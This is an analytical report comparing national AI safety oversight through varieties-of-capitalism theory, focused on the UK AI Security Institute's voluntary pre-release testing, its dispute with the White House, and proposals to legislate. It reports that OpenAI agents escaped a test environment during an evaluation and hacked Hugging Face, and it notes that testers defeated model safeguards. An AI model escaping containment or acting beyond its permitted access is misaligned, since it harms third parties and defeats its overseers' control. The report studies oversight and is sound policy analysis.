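# National institutions and the strength of AI safety oversight: liberal and coordinated market economies compared

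## Market economies, safety institutes and what counts as strong oversight

AI safety oversight is the work governments do to find out whether advanced AI models are dangerous and to respond when they are. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the companies that train them, called developers. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it can act on its own in ways that are hard to control, and whether users can easily get around its safeguards.

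Governments oversee AI safety in different ways. In some countries, officials test models before public release, but only with the developer's consent. In others, the law requires developers to hand over information, and a regulator can fine those who refuse. Some governments only publish guidance. A government can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, its engineers may find a serious flaw but have no power to act on it.

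These differences might follow from the kind of market economy a country has. Political economists' best-known scheme for classifying rich countries separates liberal market economies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, from coordinated ones, such as Germany and Japan. If market type shapes how firms deal with investors, workers and competitors, it might also shape how AI developers deal with the state. But the theory behind the scheme concerns ordinary firms and dates from 2001, long before frontier models existed, so any prediction about AI oversight has to be derived from its premises.

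### Firms, markets and associations

In 2001 Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, proposed comparing countries by how their companies get along with everyone they depend on. A firm, in their view, is only as good as its relationships, and most of those relationships are awkward. Each side could gain from cooperating, but each also has reasons to hold something back, or to fear that the other will. They single out five places where firms meet this problem:

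- Industrial relations: firms have to settle wages and working conditions with their workers, with unions and with other employers.
- Training: firms need skilled people, while workers must decide which skills are worth the effort of learning.
- Corporate governance: firms need money, and investors want some assurance of a return.
- Relations between firms: suppliers, customers and research partners share proprietary information and may exploit one another. Agreeing on technical standards belongs here too.
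- Relations with employees: staff know things about the business that managers do not, and can keep that knowledge, or their effort, to themselves.

Firms in a liberal market economy handle these problems mostly through competition, formal contracts and orders from management. In the United States, the example Hall and Soskice use, investors have little inside knowledge of the companies they fund, so they rely on published accounts and the share price. Managers hire and fire freely. Employers hesitate to pay for apprenticeships because a rival can poach the apprentice, and workers learn general skills they can carry from job to job. Technology spreads when engineers change employers or when one firm sells another a licence. Before a 1984 statute, American firms that collaborated closely risked antitrust suits for triple damages. Few industries have an association that can get its members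 to agree on a technical standard, so firms compete to establish one and the winner licenses it to the rest.

Coordinated market economies depend more on lasting relationships. In Germany, employers' associations and unions bargain over pay for a whole industry, so firms have little to gain from poaching each other's workers. The same organisations supervise apprenticeships and press large firms to take part. Investors will wait longer for a return because shared ownership, supervisory boards and membership of the same associations give them inside knowledge of the companies they fund. Managers who mislead others in this network lose standing they will need for the next joint project. Industry associations also promote common technical standards, and German courts accept unusually open-ended contracts between firms if the contracts are based on those standards.

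Hall and Soskice argue that such networks work because they let firms exchange information, monitor one another and punish anyone who breaks a bargain. The two also point to deliberation, meaning regular discussion in which firms learn what the others want and how they are likely to behave. A government that oversees AI developers also needs information, monitoring and some way to respond to bad conduct. This resemblance is the main reason to think that the theory might apply to AI oversight.

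Japan coordinates differently. Its most important networks are the *keiretsu*, families of companies that span industries, often with one large company at the centre. Firms train people and transfer technology within the family, but compete sharply with rivals in their own industry. Cooperation across an industry usually concerns less sensitive matters, such as licensing requirements. A German firm might trust its industry association with information that a Japanese firm would keep inside its group.

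Hall and Soskice use institutional complementarity to explain why these arrangements would last. Two institutions are complementary when the presence of one raises the return from the other. A German firm can promise long employment because its investors do not react to every fall in profits. An American firm under pressure from its shareholders can lay off staff quickly, and those workers have general skills that other employers want. Removing one institution makes the others work less well, so firms have a reason to defend the whole set and to press governments for new institutions that fit it. Existing institutions can also serve new purposes. For example, associations that already run apprenticeships can use the same contacts to set standards. On this account, countries will tend to handle new problems in roughly the way they handled old ones.

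Some evidence suggests that firms behave differently in the two types of economy. Hall and Soskice cite Knetter's data on how exporters respond when their country's currency rises. British firms tended to let their prices rise abroad to protect their profits, while German firms held their prices there and accepted lower returns to keep their market share. Germany and the United States also specialised in nearly opposite fields, according to patent data from the 1980s and 1990s. However, these findings concern business strategy and may be a poor guide to how a country's regulators behave.

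### Which countries belong where

Hall and Soskice treat the two types as the ends of a spectrum. They class six large rich economies as liberal: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. They class another ten, including Germany and Japan, as coordinated. France is one of six in an ambiguous position. It has a history of heavy state intervention, its top managers often come from the public service and have close ties to the state, and it lacks Germany's strong business associations.

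South Korea and Singapore do not appear in the classification, although Hall and Soskice briefly mention South Korea, along with Japan, as a place where coordination takes place through groups of companies. The European Union is not classified either, because its member countries have different market types.

Schmidt (2007), one of the scheme's many critics, argued in *Bringing the State Back Into the Varieties of Capitalism* that the literature plays down what governments do. She argued that accounting for state action gives at least three varieties of capitalism: liberal, coordinated and state-influenced. Schmidt and Thatcher (2014), in *State transformation in Italy and France*, placed Italy and France in the state-influenced group. The objection is awkward for the study of AI oversight, which needs to explain the state's behaviour.

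*Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* (Bartha, 2024) reviews several attempts by other scholars to redraw the groups. Amable (2003), who also took welfare systems into account, identified five types, which separate Germany from Japan: market-based Anglo-Saxon, Asian, continental European, social democratic and Mediterranean. Farkas (2016) sorted the members of the European Union into four clusters and placed Germany, France and the United Kingdom in the same one. Her grouping removes the contrast between Britain and Germany, but her study covered only EU members. The three economies may look alike mainly because they differ so much from the Mediterranean and eastern ones, and the gaps between the three might look wider if the sample included the United States and Japan.

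Soskice himself came to doubt that the United States belongs with the other liberal market economies. In *The American Knowledge Economy*, Soskice (2020) still held that the institutions behind American innovation are nothing like those of a coordinated economy, but he found that they also differ from Britain's. In the United Kingdom, power centres on the prime minister, the Bank of England has long had control over finance, and government has shaped the universities. American research and finance are decentralised, and American companies can grow from an invention to an enormous scale, which British companies rarely do. Bartha reports that by 2022 Soskice had concluded that the United States should be classed separately from the liberal economies. If he is right, we may learn little about liberal economies in general from American oversight, which is a problem for this comparison because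 so many of the leading AI developers are American.

*Mapping the business systems of 61 major economies* (Witt, Kabbach de Castro and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest check on this classification. It compared economies that together produced 93.5% of world output in 2013 and found nine types. The liberal group had exactly the six members that Hall and Soskice had given it. The coordinated economies were also grouped together, except for Japan, which formed its own cluster. It is unclear how much Japan's separation matters, because it depends on the statistical rule used to choose the number of clusters. Another rule produced only four clusters and put Japan back with the northern European economies.

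Witt and colleagues also calculated the institutional distance between each pair of countries, where 0 means identical on every variable. The United Kingdom is 0.14 from the United States and 0.46 from Japan. By this measure the United States looks like an ordinary liberal economy, though Soskice's case rests partly on universities and the structure of government, which the measure may not capture well. Of the unclassified countries, South Korea is nearer to Japan (0.28) than to the United Kingdom (0.35) or the United States (0.40), and Singapore is nearer to the United Kingdom (0.31) than to Japan (0.50).

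| Case | Hall and Soskice | Witt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | Liberal | Liberal |
| Germany | Coordinated | Coordinated |
| Japan | Coordinated | "Highly coordinated", a cluster of one |
| France | Ambiguous | European peripheral |
| South Korea | Not in the list; likened to Japan | Advanced emerging |
| Singapore | Not in the list | Advanced city |
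| European Union | Not a national economy | Not a national economy |

Germany is a less clear example of a coordinated economy than the table suggests. Witt and colleagues describe a 2016 test of whether institutions in 22 rich countries fit together across all five of Hall and Soskice's spheres. Only five liberal economies and Austria passed. Germany, the model coordinated economy in 2001, had since liberalised, and its result was mixed.

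The classification of the liberal group is therefore more secure than that of the coordinated group, which has only two members for comparing AI oversight, neither a clear example. The 2001 labels are still the right starting point because the predictions below depend on the 2001 theory. A result deserves little weight if it would disappear when Germany is classified as mixed or the United States is put in a category of its own.

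### What a safety institute is

Safety institutes do much of the government testing of frontier models. They are government bodies, whatever their official names, that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most are not regulators. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as the first wave, with a common design.

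All three institutes were parts of government, built around technical staff, with a narrow mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers, so they could not fine a developer, compel it to hand over a model or stop a release. Araujo and colleagues argue that a small expert body without such powers avoids much of the bureaucracy and political conflict of regulation, and can move quickly and attract researchers from industry and universities. They suggest that the institutes still had some leverage as parts of government, because developers knew that refusing to cooperate might lead to stronger enforcement later.

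The institutes' central activity was evaluation, which means testing a model on a range of tasks to see what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluations informed their research, their work on standards, and their cooperation with developers and other governments. The British, American and Japanese institutes gave testing very different weight. By October 2024 only the British institute, which had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, had published substantial results from its own evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, $10 million and about a dozen staff. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that publishes technical guidelines. Japan's institute, under an agency of the economy ministry, intended to examine evaluation methods and develop standards, and had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

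Critics at the time worried about the institutes' closeness to industry. An institute that needs companies' permission to test has to stay on good terms with them, and Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that this might affect its impartiality. They also note that developers may find the scrutiny burdensome and decline. The European Union's AI Office set up a unit for AI safety but, unlike the institutes, also enforces a law.

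This first wave does not fit the market-type explanation easily, because two liberal economies and one coordinated economy created bodies of the same basic design within about four months. Araujo and colleagues attribute the similarity to British influence around the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley. When governments copy one another, an institute's formal design may be a poor guide to its country's economy. Any effect of market type is more likely to appear in what the institutes can see and do.

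### Five measures of oversight

"Strong oversight" can mean several things, so the comparison uses five measures: access, legal basis, power to act on findings, independence and capacity. Each runs from 0 to 2. The scale is a working tool, not an established index, and some of its boundaries are matters of judgement.

| Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: what government testers get to examine in practice | Only released models, on the same terms as any customer | Some pre-deployment access, but occasional, shallow or limited to one or two developers | Regular pre-deployment access to frontier models from several leading developers, deep enough to test the models and their safeguards thoroughly |
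| Legal basis: what obliges developers to cooperate | Nothing beyond goodwill or general guidance | A voluntary agreement, or a law that sets duties without penalties | A law in force that obliges developers to give information or submit to tests, with penalties for refusal |
| Power to act on findings: what the government can do about a dangerous model | Advise the developer or publish a warning | Impose fines or order corrections, but not stop a release | Restrict, suspend or withdraw the model |
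| Independence: who controls the testing and its publication | Developers, or officials whose job is to promote the industry, decide what testers examine and publish | The government employs the testers, but ministers can redirect them or developers can limit what they publish | The law protects the body's mandate and leadership, and it publishes without needing consent |
| Capacity: whether the government has the people and money to judge a model | No staff able to test a frontier model | A small technical team, or one that relies mainly on tests that others designed | Dozens of technical staff, with secure funding, who design and run their own tests |

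Access, which concerns what happens in practice, is easy to confuse with legal basis, which concerns what a developer must do. A safety institute that tests every important model before release under voluntary agreements, but can only send the developer its findings, would score 2 on access, 1 on legal basis and 0 on power to act. A regulator that may demand any model and ban it, but has never examined one, would score 0 on access and 2 on both legal basis and power to act. Their totals, 3 and 4, are close even though the systems are very different, so the pattern of scores matters more than the sum.

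A power counts only once it is in force, since officials can't yet use a law that takes effect next year. The unit of assessment is the whole government, so a regulator's powers count even where a separate safety institute does the testing. Law from another level of government, such as an American state or the European Union, needs separate mention because the national body may have no part in enforcing it.

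Independence is the hardest of the five to score, because a body can be free of the developers and still depend on a minister who wants them to invest in the country. Good funding does not guarantee independence either, since a well-funded institute can still lose its access whenever it publishes something unwelcome.

### From the theory to predictions

The predictions below are derived from Hall and Soskice's premises. Hall and Soskice did not themselves predict the form or strength of AI oversight, and someone else could derive different predictions from the same premises. There is a precedent of sorts for this approach. In *“Varieties of Capitalism” as a School of Comparative Policy Research*, Höpner (2009) pointed out that the theory began as an account of what makes firms and nations competitive, but argued that one can still deduce hypotheses about public policy from it.

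The prediction about form takes four steps:

1. To oversee a frontier model, a government needs information that the developer regards as private, such as how the model behaves before release and where its safeguards fail.
2. Firms are reluctant to give governments such information. Hall and Soskice, who draw here on work by Wood, explain that a government is powerful and subject to unpredictable pressures, so it may go back on an agreement and use what it has learned against the firm.
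3. In a coordinated economy a business association can stand between the two. It answers to its member firms, which therefore trust it with more, and it can monitor them and apply mild sanctions. The government can set a framework and leave much of the administration to the association.
4. Associations in a liberal economy usually represent too few firms, too loosely, to do this job. The government has to fall back on tools that work at arm's length.

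We would therefore expect coordinated economies to negotiate AI standards through associations, and liberal economies to rely on contracts with individual developers, disclosure rules that let investors and customers judge for themselves, and courts that settle responsibility after something goes wrong. Hall and Soskice make a similar prediction about economic policy in general. In a passage on European Union institutions, they expect coordinated countries to favour institutions that suit informal bargains between public authorities and business associations, and liberal countries to resist agencies that would interfere with markets.

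The derivation is weaker for Japan than for Germany. If Japanese firms keep sensitive matters within their own group of companies, an industry-wide association is a poor channel for information about an unreleased model. It would probably produce general guidance more readily than close inspection. The third step also assumes that developers belong to the national network, but a foreign developer with no standing in a German association has little to lose there.

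The same theory supports two opposite predictions about the strength of oversight. The first is based on trust. Firms in a coordinated economy deal with the same officials and associations for years, and they have enough political influence to punish a government that breaks its word, so they can be open with it at less risk. Hall and Soskice attribute British governments' repeated failures to reorganise industry to an executive so powerful that business was unwilling to trust it. By this reasoning, a developer should show more to a German government than to a British one. Hall and Soskice also expect firms in liberal economies to respond to international competition by lobbying for deregulation, and governments there to be sympathetic. If trust matters in this way, coordinated economies should score higher on access, even where the law demands little.

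The opposite prediction is that close ties shield firms from scrutiny. An association that can punish a government for breaking a bargain can also punish it for proposing a strict rule, and it answers to its members rather than the public. According to Hall and Soskice, governments tend to support new regulation only when it preserves their firms' main competitive advantages. A trusted association may also keep the information it receives private, so that outsiders never learn what the testers found. A liberal government has fewer such bargains to protect, and if its executive is strong, it can impose a rule over the industry's objections. On this view, coordinated economies should score lower on independence and on power to act.

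Trust and shielding could both operate at once. A coordinated country might obtain deep access and do nothing with it, a combination that would be visible in separate scores for access and action but not in a single ranking. But if a theory is compatible with both strong and weak oversight, finding either one does little to support it. Results on strength can show which mechanism looks more plausible, but they can do little to confirm that market type is the cause.

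The theory's prediction about form is easier to refute. It would fail if a coordinated economy governed developers mainly by detailed statute or by separate agreements with each company, or if a liberal one let an industry association write the standards. It would also be weakened if countries of the same type differed as much from each other as from countries of the other type. There are four liberal cases and only two coordinated ones, so a single coordinated country that didn't fit would remove half of the evidence from that group.

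## The United Kingdom: early access by voluntary agreement

No British law obliges a developer to show the government a frontier model before releasing it. The AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has still examined many of the leading American models before release, because the developers allowed it. The institute has plenty of expertise and usually good access, but almost no power. In September 2026 a White House request to two companies interrupted that access, and British politicians spent the next two months arguing about whether to require it by law.

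### From promises to tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of developers agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. A company that broke these public promises risked little more than embarrassment.

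Some companies were slow to keep their commitments, and by the following spring the institute still could not get access to some of the models it meant to test. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, since a refusal would break the summit agreement. According to Research Professional News, the MPs' report of 28 May 2024 expressed "major concern" about the lack of access but praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team. The institute therefore had people who could do the testing before it had all the models. Because there was no law to enforce, naming the companies was about the heaviest sanction available.

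In April 2024 the UK and US governments agreed to develop tests together. That autumn their institutes carried out their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the results in November and those for OpenAI's o1 in December. Both exercises covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The testers also tried to get round Claude's built-in safeguards, and mostly succeeded. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. In both reports, the institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

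Joint testing involved the developers' home government, which probably made the companies more comfortable about sharing. It also made British access depend partly on relations with Washington.

By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, or roughly one a month since it opened, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that the institute tests models both before and after release, so the figure may include some that were already public. A minister also told Parliament, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment. Ministers have an interest in saying so, but this account differs greatly from the complaints of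 2024.

### What testers see and what happens to their findings

Safety testers want to know what a model can do without its safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to defeat. An ordinary customer's account is of limited use for measuring dangerous abilities because the model will refuse many of the relevant requests. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the British testers versions of its models with some guardrails removed, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes that they then tested again. This is deep access, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily and other developers might not.

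Developers also have discretion over how long testing lasts. No statute sets a minimum, so the length of a test depends on how early a developer hands over the model and how soon it wants to launch.

The findings go to the developer and inform the government's decisions. The institute can suggest changes to a model's safeguards, but the developer decides whether to make them and when to release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a case that a peer described in the House of Lords in June 2026. The peer said that before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos, the institute had found ways round their safeguards, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. Anthropic released the model regardless. The peer asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent such launches. In reply, the minister confirmed that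 the institute had tested both models before launch.

The exchange is weaker evidence of recklessness than it may seem. Testers had also defeated most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024, and if developers had to withhold every model with a known weakness, they might never release any. A reasonable regulator could have allowed the launch on the same findings, but no regulator had the power to decide. On the scale set out earlier, Britain scores 0 for power to act on findings, because its testers can advise and its ministers can complain, but neither can require anything.

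The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came close to saying this in October 2026, when he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) printed the remark as a message to developers, but it could not bind them.

### Staff, money and place in government

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. Two years earlier it had dozens of researchers. The government promised it an additional £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and another £100 million for a new laboratory working on AI and biosecurity. Britain fairly clearly scores 2 on capacity.

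The institute has also moved within government. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* reports that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, took over the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. A new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet directs overall strategy, and the AI minister now attends Cabinet.

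The institute's closeness to the prime minister gives it a chance to be heard. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed how uncertain this was. The next day he read from the letter to a committee of MPs and promised to publish it. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

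Closeness to ministers does not make the institute independent, however. The department that houses the testers also wants public services to use more AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put protection from threats in the same package as help for British AI firms to grow. Ministers can also change the institute's direction without asking Parliament. When they renamed it in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. That focus may have been sensible, but no statute had required ministers to keep the old one.

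MPs have had trouble reaching the institute too. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier, in July, was still unconfirmed. Institute staff did give evidence in October. The right score for independence is 1, because the government employs the testers and no developer runs them, but ministers can redirect their work and developers control the access it depends on.

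### Who tests first: September and October 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An American official told Politico that the government made the request because the developers were American companies and because it wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received them.

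The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it had not always prevented early British testing, since the institute had tested Mythos and Fable before they launched earlier in the year. When the American review comes first, the institute can test a model before launch only if the developer waits; otherwise it tests a model that is already public.

Four models appear in the reports:

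| Model | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not given to the British institute; Anthropic limited it to a set of US organisations |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Launched on 22 September; reportedly covered by the request |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Launched on 22 September; reportedly covered by the request |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Launched on 22 September; reportedly covered by the request |

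The evidence is firmest for Mythos 5.1, because Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, uses Politico's reporting to link the other three to the request, and counts them as the institute's second setback that month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

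The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, adds that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions. The next day the Cabinet Office gave the report some support by announcing that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government.

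The reversal was reported 17 days after the first report of the request. The British announcement came 20 days after the launches on 22 September. The gap was longer for Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September, but almost certainly no longer than six weeks. These are estimates, because the request may have reached the companies before Politico heard of it, and the phrase "latest generation" does not make clear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

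The three-week interruption was short compared with three years of cooperation, but the institute permanently lost the chance to find flaws in the three models launched on 22 September before the public had them. It could later study the public versions, and perhaps negotiate for more access. Developers were releasing new models so often that even a brief interruption affected several.

The 2026 dispute also showed that the developers' own government could obstruct access. Critics of voluntary testing had mostly worried that developers would refuse, as some did in 2024. Washington had stronger tools than a polite request. Earlier in 2026, Bloomberg reported, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

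Britain still scores 2 for access because its testers have had regular and deep access to unreleased models from several leading developers, and access had resumed by mid-October. Someone who gave more weight to the interruption in September could fairly score it 1. Britain scores 1 for legal basis either way, because it has only voluntary agreements in force for access to frontier models.

### Attempts to legislate

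Labour promised to change this before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the first King's Speech of Keir Starmer's government, which set out its planned laws, made a similar commitment. In its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules. It also planned to give the institute a statutory basis, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records. The stated aim of this plan was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so even if ministers had carried it out, it might have protected the institute's existence without requiring developers to hand over their models.

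The commitment faded over the following year. At the end of March 2025, when an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute, the government was still "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July, the same minister answered a similar question by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and saying that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under this approach, a medical regulator, for example, oversees AI in medicine, but no one is responsible for regulating the underlying model. Rough found in October 2026 that the government had not introduced the promised law. It had acquired powers to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, aimed particularly at illegal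 AI-generated content, but had not used them.

A run of incidents in the summer of 2026 revived the subject. In the best known, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in early September peers called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. The government would not yet commit itself. Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

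Less than a month later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment about AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill was already before Parliament and was meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from attack. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's official purpose was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow, along with consultation with industry.

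Smith (2026), an opponent of the clause, read it much more broadly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* argued that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. If an essential service, such as an energy company or data centre, relies on a model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier and bring it within the bill.

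The two descriptions are compatible, since investigating incidents requires a right to inspect and test. But if Smith is right about the route, the clause leaves a gap for unreleased models. A power that begins with suppliers to hospitals or energy companies applies most naturally to models those organisations already use. Ministers might fill the gap by writing the later rules broadly, or by relying on the developer's existing products to bring the whole company into scope. Otherwise the clause would help more with investigations after an incident than with testing before release.

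Smith also complained about speed. The government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Monday 26 October was likely to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. Even if the bill passed, the institute would not have a working right to test until the detailed rules followed, so the clause does not raise Britain's scores yet. Once in force, with penalties for refusal, it could raise the score for legal basis from 1 to 2. Its effect on the score for power to act would depend on whether the sanctions apply to dangerous models or only to uncooperative companies.

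### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest official case against the voluntary system came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the business department. It had heard in October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the institute and senior officials, according to its announcement of the inquiry. It admired the institute and called its work "invaluable". But it found ten things missing from the British system:

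1. A definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Statutory powers to obtain access to models.
3. Independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Sufficient controls on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release.
5. Evidence of safety before release.
6. Compulsory reporting of incidents.
7. Powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
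9. Adequate rules on liability and redress.
10. Sufficient protection for whistleblowers.

The committee made recommendations on all ten, so it wants the government to have both a legal right of access and a power to stop releases. Each depends on the other. If the institute had a right to test but nobody could stop a launch, the Fable case could happen again exactly as the peer described it. Without test results, ministers deciding whether to stop a launch would have to rely on what the developer told them or act on suspicion.

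The fourth item, controls on internal use, may matter as much as either of those. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a government test shortly before public release would have come too late to prevent it. The British arrangement developed around public release, but companies now run very capable models for their own purposes well before then. Officials enforcing controls on internal use would be much more involved in a company's daily work than the institute has been so far.

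Irreversible releases pose a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy and run the model, and a later order to withdraw it achieves little. The committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A power to stop such releases would have to apply before publication, to companies with no particular reason to ask for British permission.

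Besides a new regulator, the committee suggested that five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. This request seems fair, since the main proposal at the time was a late amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

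Burnham gave his first substantial answer on 30 November, in an exchange with Liam Byrne, the committee's chair. Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. As Byrne pointed out, this overlaps with some of the committee's work. But the principles give nobody a right to inspect a model, and Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation leading into Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

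### The case for staying voluntary

The institute became good at its job without legal powers, and some of its supporters would say it did so because it lacked them. Part of their argument is that a statute may take years to pass and longer to amend. Labour's promised law, if drafted in 2024, might have overlooked agents that break out of their test environments. The committee partly agrees and wants regulation to become more flexible, but it thinks the pace of AI development is a reason to start regulating.

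Trust is a more serious consideration. Developers show the institute unfinished safeguards and models with guardrails removed, and get free expert criticism in return. If the testers could also impose fines, a company's lawyers might start to limit what its engineers shared. The committee wants to protect and strengthen voluntary cooperation, so it evidently doesn't want the law to replace it. But it objects that cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. One way to keep both cooperation and enforcement would be to leave testing to the institute and have a separate regulator enforce the law, although developers would probably suspect that anything they showed the institute might reach the regulator.

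Supporters also worry about recruitment, because the institute competes with very rich companies for staff and the freedom of a research body is one of the few advantages it can offer. The committee agrees that the institute's access to talent needs protecting. But it is hard to see why legal backing would drive researchers away, and some would surely prefer a job in which a serious finding could delay a launch. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect child mill workers achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He makes a good point that laws need expert institutions behind them, but those inspectors also had an Act of Parliament to enforce and could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

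The best argument for keeping the system voluntary is that Britain has little legal reach over the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledges. Britain can regulate what they sell in Britain, but its main threat is to keep out products that British businesses and cyber defenders want. Smith makes this point and adds that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own to fall back on. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

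Those figures are less damaging to the committee than Smith suggests. Britain had no law on frontier models, so compulsory testing cannot explain its 7%. Other rules or commercial priorities must account for it. The EU has such a law, and its figure is four percentage points higher. Even if the whole difference were due to that law, which is unlikely, the law's effect would be modest. A British law that could halt a release might have a larger effect, especially if developers decided that Britain's market was too small to be worth the trouble.

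September's dispute partly supports each side. A statutory right of access would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal duty in Britain to set against the White House's request, and companies take duties more seriously than requests. But if Washington had turned its request into an order, the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and they would probably have obeyed Washington. Diplomacy seems to have restored access in October. This is presumably why the committee wants an international convention as well as domestic law, and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

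On balance, the committee's case is stronger on what happens after a test than on access. Britain can legislate on the release of models on its own territory, and ministers accountable to Parliament are the right people to decide which risks the public should bear. But a law alone won't secure early access to models on American servers. Britain will still need the goodwill of the developers and the US government for that.

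### A liberal economy with unusual access

The form of British oversight is close to what the market-type theory predicts. The institute deals with each developer separately, without going through a business association. The October clause departs somewhat from the prediction by moving towards regulation by statute, although it is not yet a working system. However, the clause appeared late and with little negotiation, which is consistent with Hall and Soskice's picture of a powerful British executive.

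The theory predicts that firms will be wary of confiding in an executive like Britain's, yet developers have shown British officials some of their most sensitive material. They may have trusted the institute because it had no powers. A new law that allowed Britain to compel disclosure would test this explanation. If companies then shared less, the theory's account of trust would look stronger than it does now. Alternatively, Britain's strong access may have little to do with its type of economy and more to do with its early start, its skilled staff or the developers' offices in London.

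## The United States: voluntary federal testing and binding state law

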